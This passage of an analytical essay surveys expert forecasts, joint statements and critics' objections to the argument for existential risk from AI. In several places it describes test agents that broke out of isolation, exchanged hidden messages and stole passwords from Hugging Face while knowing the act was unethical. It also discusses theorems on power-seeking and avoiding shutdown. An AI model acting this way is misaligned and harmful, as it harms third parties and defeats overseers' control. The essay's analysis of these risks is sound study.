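| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | 46 billion dollars | 70 billion dollars |

The experts therefore thought that much more capable AI would make a catastrophe this century about five times as likely. With rapid progress, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, so AI would account for more of the risk than war, disease and all other causes combined. They expected rapid progress to raise cybercrime losses by only about half, and of the outcomes in the survey, the risk of catastrophe was the most affected by AI capability.

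The forecasters' written reasons help explain this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed about the same thing in 2021. The forecasters also differed on AI's share of the total risk. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial too.

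These figures don't give an overall probability of catastrophe, because that also depends on how likely rapid progress is. An earlier report from the panel seemed to put the chance of rapid progress at 23%, but members had been asked to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Someone who answered 23% might be certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, or might think there was a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected in November 2025 that the survey had not asked for a probability.

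A catastrophe of this size also differs from the outcomes in the other surveys because it could kill a billion people without threatening the survival of the species. But the definition excludes the kind of peaceful loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would count as disempowerment.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happened, both the experts and the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians, which is only approximate, gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

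The threshold is low enough that either of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes would have met it if AI had controlled the plane's flight software. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, then from military systems, and less often from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An AI system does not have to be general to cause errors in infrastructure.

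The superforecasters' 70% is compatible with the 0.38% from 2022, because a person can expect AI to cause a deadly accident and still think that it will almost certainly not kill everyone. The superforecasters may also have changed their minds about AI since 2022.

### Different meanings of catastrophe

Another study appears far more pessimistic about the near future. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations took no new measures against AI risks. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power,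 and false information.

In this study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The forecasting panel reserved the word for hundreds of millions of deaths and treated $100 billion of damage as a smaller harm. A severe cyberattack could therefore count as a catastrophe in this study but not in the panel's.

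The definitions may not explain the whole difference. If each of the 18 risks had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The panel's figures imply only about 16% by 2031 for an event that might kill as few as 50 people. The risks in the Delphi study overlap a great deal, so 85% is too high, and the panel's question excluded harm to democracy or privacy. But judging one danger at a time can lead people to give each a noticeable probability without checking whether the total is believable. Soares saw the reverse problem in Carlsmith's method, where dividing one disaster into many necessary steps could make it seem too unlikely.

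The experts thought ordinary, cost-effective precautions would help, but not enough. Even with these precautions, they put all 24 risks above 5% and five of them above 10%.

### Views on slowing down

In 2023, AI researchers were divided over how fast the field should move. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, including 5% who chose much slower, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. However, 70% thought society should give AI safety research higher priority.

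More recent results suggest greater unease. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In September, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) described a survey of US national security professionals. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI.

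AI researchers' opinions may well have shifted since 2023, but the change from 35% to more than half doesn't measure the size of the shift. The 2023 question was about all AI progress, and a researcher could want to restrain a few leading companies but hope that medical AI would advance faster. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who would accept a short delay with people who want a ban.

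## Is there a consensus among researchers?

People who claim that researchers agree about existential risk from AI may mean that the risk deserves serious attention, that a catastrophe is probable, or that AI development should slow down. A researcher can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may still think it deserves serious attention, because 2% of eight billion lives is 160 million. Another researcher may put the chance at 20% but oppose slowing down in one country because a less careful rival would take the lead.

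### What the joint statements ask for

The best-known statement on the subject is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Its hundreds of signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

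The sentence contains no probability, no date and no policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about extreme risks in public. Critics replied that some of the signatories were still investing heavily in the technology.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" of AI advancing too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

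The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their joint text gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a much milder reason. He signed partly to establish that many people see a possible need for coordination.

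A list of signatures shows that many people hold a view, but not what share of the field does, because people who disagree have no way to record it on the list. The companies also have thousands of other employees, who may have objected to the statement, worried about signing it or never seen it.

### What official assessments conclude about likelihood

*The Singapore Consensus* is an agreement about research priorities, not about how dangerous AI is. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drafted a list of priorities for safety research and revised it with more than 100 participants at a conference in April 2025. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from leading Chinese institutions.

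Song and colleagues found no expert consensus on the likelihood of losing control of AI. They quoted the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which described three groups of experts. Some considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it modestly likely but serious enough to need attention. People who disagree about the likelihood can still agree on the need for research. Early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but it may be too late to take any once there is clear evidence.

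The 2025 report found broad consensus that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Song and colleagues repeated this judgement and listed the capabilities that would matter: acting and planning independently, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computers, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research.

The newest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February and reached the same conclusion about the systems of that time, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The definition of loss of control has changed slightly, from people having "no clear path to regaining control" in the Singapore document to regaining control being extremely costly or impossible in the 2026 report.

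Both judgements came before the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used many of the skills on the Singapore list. People eventually stopped the agents, so the incident met neither definition. No AI system is known to have caused a lasting loss of control, but researchers can no longer safely assume that models lack most of the relevant skills.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, studied the break-in. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Bengio said that people could lose control of a system that has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it and works in surroundings that don't prevent it. He said all three conditions had now come together outside the laboratory.

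The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition for a few weeks before the company stopped its tests. The panel's experts thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

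These assessments are not independent. Bengio chaired the 2025 report, helped plan the Singapore conference and co-chairs the UN panel, and the Singapore document took its conclusion about likelihood from the 2025 report. But Bengio is also one of the best-known people to have warned about the danger. If experts had agreed that loss of control was likely, these groups would have had good reason to report it.

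### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. He later suggested on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Other researchers added warnings, and some rejected the idea. The table gives views that news outlets and the researchers themselves published that month, though some estimates are older. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, depending on who uses it.

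| Who | Outcome | Deadline | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None reported | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | None reported | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | None reported | 10–20% |
| An Anthropic safety researcher | Death of all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
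| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Doom" | None reported | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Death of all humans | 2030 | Will not happen |

Scribner collected the estimates from Yampolskiy, Amodei, Hinton and LeCun. The Anthropic researcher's figure comes from *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware), and Nanda's comes from *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

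Of the people in the table who gave a number, only Yampolskiy thought catastrophe more likely than not. Nanda called his own 10% "ridiculously high", which is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would close it, even though it would probably stand. Most of these warnings therefore support paying attention to the risk without supporting the stronger claim that catastrophe is probable.

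LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, but they do not all agree about how dangerous it is. LeCun and Hinton both describe estimates of the danger as wild guesses, and Hinton told CNN that people who give such figures are reporting a gut feeling.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rejects the prediction that humans will be extinct by 2030, but this doesn't contradict Nanda, whose reported estimate has no deadline. Marcus also accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real.

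### Two letters from mathematicians

Mathematicians published two open letters that September, but only one of them was about existential risk.

The first was a letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published its full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. "Misalignment" in the title refers to a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. The companies use famous problems to test their models and often rush to announce solutions. The medallists see solving problems as a way to reach the primary goal of understanding, and working on problems also trains students. The letter warns of a threat to intellectual work in general but doesn't mention extinction.

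More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but their signatures don't show that they all worry about human survival.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, didn't sign the letter, and his main reason also had little to do with danger. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explained that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He didn't want to tell the second group, in which he included himself, that their attitude was wrong. He agreed that mathematics faced a crisis. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him.

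The second letter came from 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the academy's president, they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians could see how fast AI was advancing without relying on what the companies told them.

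Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) covered the appeal, which later gathered almost 200 signatures, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2026). The Society responded with a conference. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) doubted that the signatories had this in mind.

WebMind, a Macedonian news site, lists Gowers among the signatories of this letter. In October he described his view in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had joined the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He was less worried than Tsimerman and had until recently been more anxious about climate change. He doesn't claim that the risk is high, but he argues for taking it seriously because if mathematicians could lower the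 probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

### Incentives and expertise

Many people suspect that warnings from AI companies are advertising, because a technology that could end the world sounds like a powerful product. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the September warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that extinction is a story the AI industry has imposed.

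Some current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind reject this explanation. In videos collected by the non-profit Palisade Research, they said their concerns were sincere and that AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic plans to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors believe, but it seems unlikely to be meant to attract buyers.

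The advertising explanation is even less plausible for the Fellows of the Royal Society, who stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the industry. Mathematicians do have another interest in the matter, since AI is taking over some of their work. Gowers wrote that language models had removed one of the main motives for his group's research.

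LeCun founded an AI company that strict limits on AI might harm. Marcus has criticised AI companies' claims for years, so he had a reputation to defend when he rejected a warning that assumed very fast progress. People with and without a financial stake in AI therefore appear on both sides, so money does not explain the disagreement well.

Expertise is a more useful guide, but each group is expert in only part of the question. Mathematicians can judge how quickly models have improved at mathematics, which is good evidence about the speed of AI progress but much weaker evidence about whether a model would seek power. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Marcus considers him well placed to describe what people there think, but not to judge everything he warns about.

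### How far the agreement reaches

The claim that loss of control deserves serious attention comes closest to a consensus. Leaders of competing AI companies, AI safety researchers and the experts behind the main international assessments all accept it. Support is milder in the wider field. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted safety research to have higher priority, but few name extinction as their greatest worry. Not everyone agrees, and Marcus believes constant attention to extinction has made matters worse.

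There is no consensus that a catastrophe is probable, even among the people who issued the warnings. The official assessments either report disagreement or give no estimate.

Opinion has moved furthest on slowing down, but people mean different things by it. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Both companies released new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said the companies' version of slowing down was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated how much they needed to wait for one another.

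More than half of the researchers in a survey reported in November favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but that is not a consensus. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a narrower request, for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta support it.

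## Which steps of the argument for existential risk do critics reject?

Critics of the argument for existential risk from AI reject different steps. Some expect even very capable systems to have little power, some doubt that a machine can want anything, and some expect a slightly wrong goal to do only slight harm. Carlsmith's argument needs all six of its premises, so a critic needs to refute only one. Two critics can therefore put the risk near zero for reasons that contradict each other.

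### Does capability bring power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the step from capability to power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but took decades to do it. Separate limits apply to how fast researchers can invent methods, how fast companies can turn them into products, and how fast people and organisations can adopt those products and change how they work.

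For example, suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. An AI system that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven, but making the system smarter would not shorten the trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of advanced AI without any breakthrough in alignment. Engineers already know how to restrict a program's access, monitor it and halt it automatically, as the futures exchange did during the flash crash of 2010. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they think drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

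The word "normal" caused some confusion, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But their critics also disagree with the substance. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including slow adoption, speed limits on progress and the claim that control is enough without alignment. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that they ask the wrong question, because AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

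People have also been quicker to trust machines with serious decisions than the essay suggests. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) mentions guided missiles, trading algorithms and Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

A more basic problem is that the speed limits mainly apply to people who need others' cooperation, such as drug companies that have to wait for trials, and not to someone who wants to do harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the break-in did not depend on how quickly hospitals or banks were adopting AI. The incident also gives the essay some support, because ordinary security work removed the agents from Hugging Face's systems in about two days, although ordinary isolation had failed to hold them.

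Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off in 2025, but have since qualified their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

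By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were announcing a new organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, although models have improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check.

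This argument has held up fairly well as an account of how fast AI will change ordinary work. Its case for dismissing existential risk now depends on whether AI systems can soon do open-ended AI research, which the people who proposed it are treating as an open empirical question.

### One agent or many services?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI would become superhuman at almost everything, but doubted that anyone would need to put all those abilities into one agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of narrow services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services.

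A city could manage its traffic this way, with one service forecasting crowds, another proposing timings for the lights, a third checking the proposal for dangers, and engineers choosing among the options. If the city needed something new, such as a plan for evacuating a stadium, another service would develop a program for it. Together the services could handle any traffic problem, but none of them would have a plan for the city's future or a reason to stay switched on. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, with each service improving some component and no system setting out to improve itself.

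Nielsen gives an economic reason to doubt that developers would stop there. Personal assistants, military robots and trading systems all work "better" when they can act for themselves, and markets reward autonomy much more than safety. A customer who has to pass the output of one service to the next will probably pay for an agent that does the whole job.

Drexler's picture has done badly as a forecast, since the leading companies of 2026 sell general models and compete over how long those models can work without help. It is harder to dismiss as a design, because developers often run a general model as many separate copies, each with a limited task, which keeps some of the advantages of services.

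OpenAI used a somewhat similar setup in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, giving each agent one exercise, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. A narrow signal-timing program would have had no use for such messages. The agents had a general model's knowledge of passwords, networks and other agents, so giving each a narrow task did not make it a narrow system. Drexler's design might still work with components that are themselves narrow, but few companies seem to want to build their main products that way.

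### Would an AI want anything?

Yann LeCun thinks people mistake human drives for a part of intelligence. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did. They argued that machines have no such history, and nobody needs to give them those drives. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument for years. In October, Alexander (2026) wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he had challenged Pinker to a public debate.

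In a 2019 online exchange with LeCun, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that a robot told to fetch coffee doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine a goal like that without safeguards, and that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee.

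The incidents of 2026 give some support to both Russell and LeCun. The agents that stole passwords from Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on a test, and nothing suggests that they had a drive to dominate anyone, which fits Russell's point that a system can do harm without one. But none of them is known to have tried to keep running after its test, as LeCun would expect when a system's task soon ends. LeCun's reply gets weaker as companies give agents longer tasks, and it assumes that the safeguards work.

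A related objection is that computers don't want anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Computational Complexity, fully accepts that a crafty AI determined to destroy humanity could do so. It rejects an earlier step in their argument, where they reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Gowers used to argue that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill us, and he doubted that it had any. This was his main argument in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released. He now calls his arguments of that time "layer-1", meaning that they come to mind first and have well-known answers. A person can still hold a layer-1 position, but only by responding to those answers.

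In this case the answer depends on what "want" means. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes Gowers's definition, which covers only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", not feelings. People already say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without settling what it feels. Dung uses much the same test for whether a system has a goal.

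Cheung summarises Gowers's estimate of the risk as a product of three probabilities:

*P*(doom) = *P*(*W*) × *P*(*K* | *W*) × *P*(*A* | *K*, *W*)

The probability of doom is the product of three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill people if it has wants, and that it can do so if it wants to. Gowers now puts the first at "basically 100%", partly because of the Hugging Face incident. If someone raised the first from 20% to 100% and left the other two at 10% and 50%, the product would rise from 1% to 5%. Accepting that AI has wants therefore removes a reason for ignoring the other two questions, though it doesn't make doom likely.

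Read literally, the formula also leaves out deaths that a system causes only as a side effect of pursuing another goal, a danger that Phillips and Yudkowsky discussed in *The Spectator*.

AI agents and animals may still differ deeply. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that today's AI agents act for purposes that people have imposed on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He doesn't think this difference depends on being made of cells, and he sees tiny hints that AI could develop in the same direction. The distinction matters for what we owe to AI systems. It gives less protection against misalignment, because people can easily give a system the wrong purpose, even when it has none of its own, like the software that parked its car on the ramp.

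### Can a highly intelligent system keep a bad goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon think the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their 2021 paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

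Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say it relies on general intelligence to predict superintelligence, but on instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, to predict bad goals. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, seems to need the instrumental sense. A machine that surpassed people at everything should also be better at judging whether its goals are worth pursuing, and might give up a foolish one. Müller and Cannon therefore say that the argument fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout.

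Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied the same year that the argument works with instrumental intelligence alone. A system that could plan, invent and persuade better than people would be dangerous whether or not it was also wise. It could even be an excellent moral philosopher and still be dangerous. Suppose a machine's only goal is a high average traffic speed, and it considers whether it ought to care about the people waiting on the side street. It has to judge that question by some standard, and its own is average speed, by which starting to care would be a mistake.

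Häggström has the stronger argument, at least about what is possible. People who understand that natural selection shaped them to reproduce still use contraception.

Experiments with language models also fit poorly with the idea that intelligence alone determines a system's goals. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave vicious advice, though it had presumably not forgotten what people consider right and wrong. A small amount of training had changed what it did with that knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues showed that a small amount can also improve a model's behaviour.

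Müller and Cannon's objection is probably the weakest of these, but its failure doesn't make bad goals likely. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how to treat people decently, and their developers train them to act accordingly. So good goals may be common in practice, even if intelligence doesn't guarantee them.

### How much harm would a slightly wrong goal do?

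Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, does not dismiss the risk, but in 2022 she published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long list of gaps in the usual argument. One is that an AI system's goals could differ a little from ours without causing a disaster, just as people's values differ from one another's.

Grace compared learning human values to learning what a face looks like. Nobody can write down rules for drawing a convincing human face, but software had learned to draw one from examples, including features such as the nose that nobody had told it to include. Software might learn human values about as well.

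The comparison leaves out what happens when a system searches for the highest possible score. A program that draws faces produces images similar to its examples. If it instead searched for the image that a face detector scored highest, it might find a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. Average speed failed as a goal in the same way on the simulated ramp. Whether small errors in a goal matter therefore depends on how strongly the system optimises for it.

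Grace also pointed out that the argument seems to prove too much, because it would apply to corporations as well. A large corporation can do things no individual can, it pursues goals that differ from humanity's, and it has reasons to gather money and influence. Corporations do a good deal of harm, but they haven't disempowered humanity. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a corporation has to employ people, who can refuse to cooperate, resign or call the police. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove the need for employees.

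Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a system's goals can be misaligned without being wrong enough to threaten human control. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. To end human control of the world, a system would have to care far too little about people losing that control, or care about something else so much that it outweighed the loss.

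To see how the second case could arise, suppose that a system loses a million points if humanity is disempowered and gains one point for each unit of whatever it is pursuing. It will leave people in charge if it can never gain more than a thousand points, but not if it could gain a billion by using the whole planet. A great deal therefore depends on whether the goal has a ceiling, which is one reason an agent with a limited task is less frightening than one with an unlimited goal.

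Thorstad also doubts that future systems will take instructions as literally as the stories suggest. Russell imagined a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gave everyone tumours because that was the fastest way to run trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, already an old model, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives, not to create unnecessary harm. He also thinks that known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal come mostly from very simple systems, such as a game-playing program that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened.

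This was a good answer to Russell's story, but events in 2026 have weakened it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical, and joined it anyway. A model can give the right moral answer when a philosopher questions it and still do something else in the middle of a long task. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires, and this is still true in December 2026.

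Yudkowsky still answers that nobody would get a second try, even after what he called in *The Spectator* a "little mistake". He also described AI systems as "more grown than built", which makes mistakes harder to find beforehand. These points show why an uncorrected error would be so serious, but not that a little mistake would lead the system to kill anyone, which is the step Grace and Thorstad question.

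### Can we count the possible goals?

Another reason to expect bad goals is that there are so many of them. A model that behaves well in training might care about behaving well, or it might have any of countless other goals and behave well for now because that serves them. If so many bad goals are compatible with good behaviour, the reasoning goes, training will probably produce one of them. Carlsmith examined such arguments at length in 2023.

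The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to sort its training pictures into cats and dogs, and then sees 20 new ones. There are about a million (2²⁰) ways to label them, all compatible with a perfect record in training, but only one is completely right. If we went by the count, we would expect the network to do no better than guessing. But trained networks usually do much better, because training favours some solutions over others.

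Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Far more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so it makes sense to give simple rules more weight. This weighting explains why networks learn to recognise cats, but it would also favour a simple hidden goal, which might be simpler than the complicated mix of things that people actually want.

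Both sides therefore agree that counting possible goals proves nothing by itself, and that the important question is what training favours. Researchers can test this, and the first results are somewhat worrying. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, ordinary training on examples that were bad in one narrow way favoured a model that was bad in general. But nobody has shown that training on good examples favours a hidden bad goal.

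### Do theorems show that AI will seek power?

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the default. Thorstad thinks they have defended a weaker claim than they need, as have many people who argue informally. He distinguishes three claims, which are easier to tell apart in an example about money.

| Claim | Everyday version | Version about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Money would help most people achieve their goals | Power would help most AI systems achieve theirs |
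| Goal pursuit | Most people try to earn some money | Many AI systems would try to gain some power |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Most people would take over the world for its money | Many AI systems would try to gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently |

The last claim is absurd when applied to everyday life. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for existential risk has to explain why AI systems would lack such scruples or set them aside.

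The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. It values future rewards less than immediate ones, according to a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

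*R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from there if it acted perfectly. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could expect to do from its current state, whatever its goals turned out to be.

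Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for "most" reward functions. They also prove that choosing the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal, if the agent can't reach the same states by some other action. They define "most" by shuffling a set of rewards among the states in every possible way.

In an invented example, an agent must either shut down or enter a room. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while the room has two states and the agent can stay in either. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent is patient enough to go wherever the 3 is. The 3 is in the room in four of the six possible orders, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If the room had 99 states and every state still had a different reward, 99% of reward functions would favour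 avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. By their definition, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

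The second criticism uses a joke to make a serious point. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland has 18 states and the room still has two, the highest of the 20 rewards is in Dreamland 90% of the time. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose to count sheep for ever.

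If this is right, there is a very easy way to make AI safe. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as just another kind of shutdown, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. Thorstad has some sympathy for this objection, which also removes the support for the original conclusion.

Finally, we can't learn much about an agent's actual values by shuffling them. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. A crime comes top in three-quarters of the 24 ways to rank these options. This doesn't mean that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, which don't get their values at random from training.

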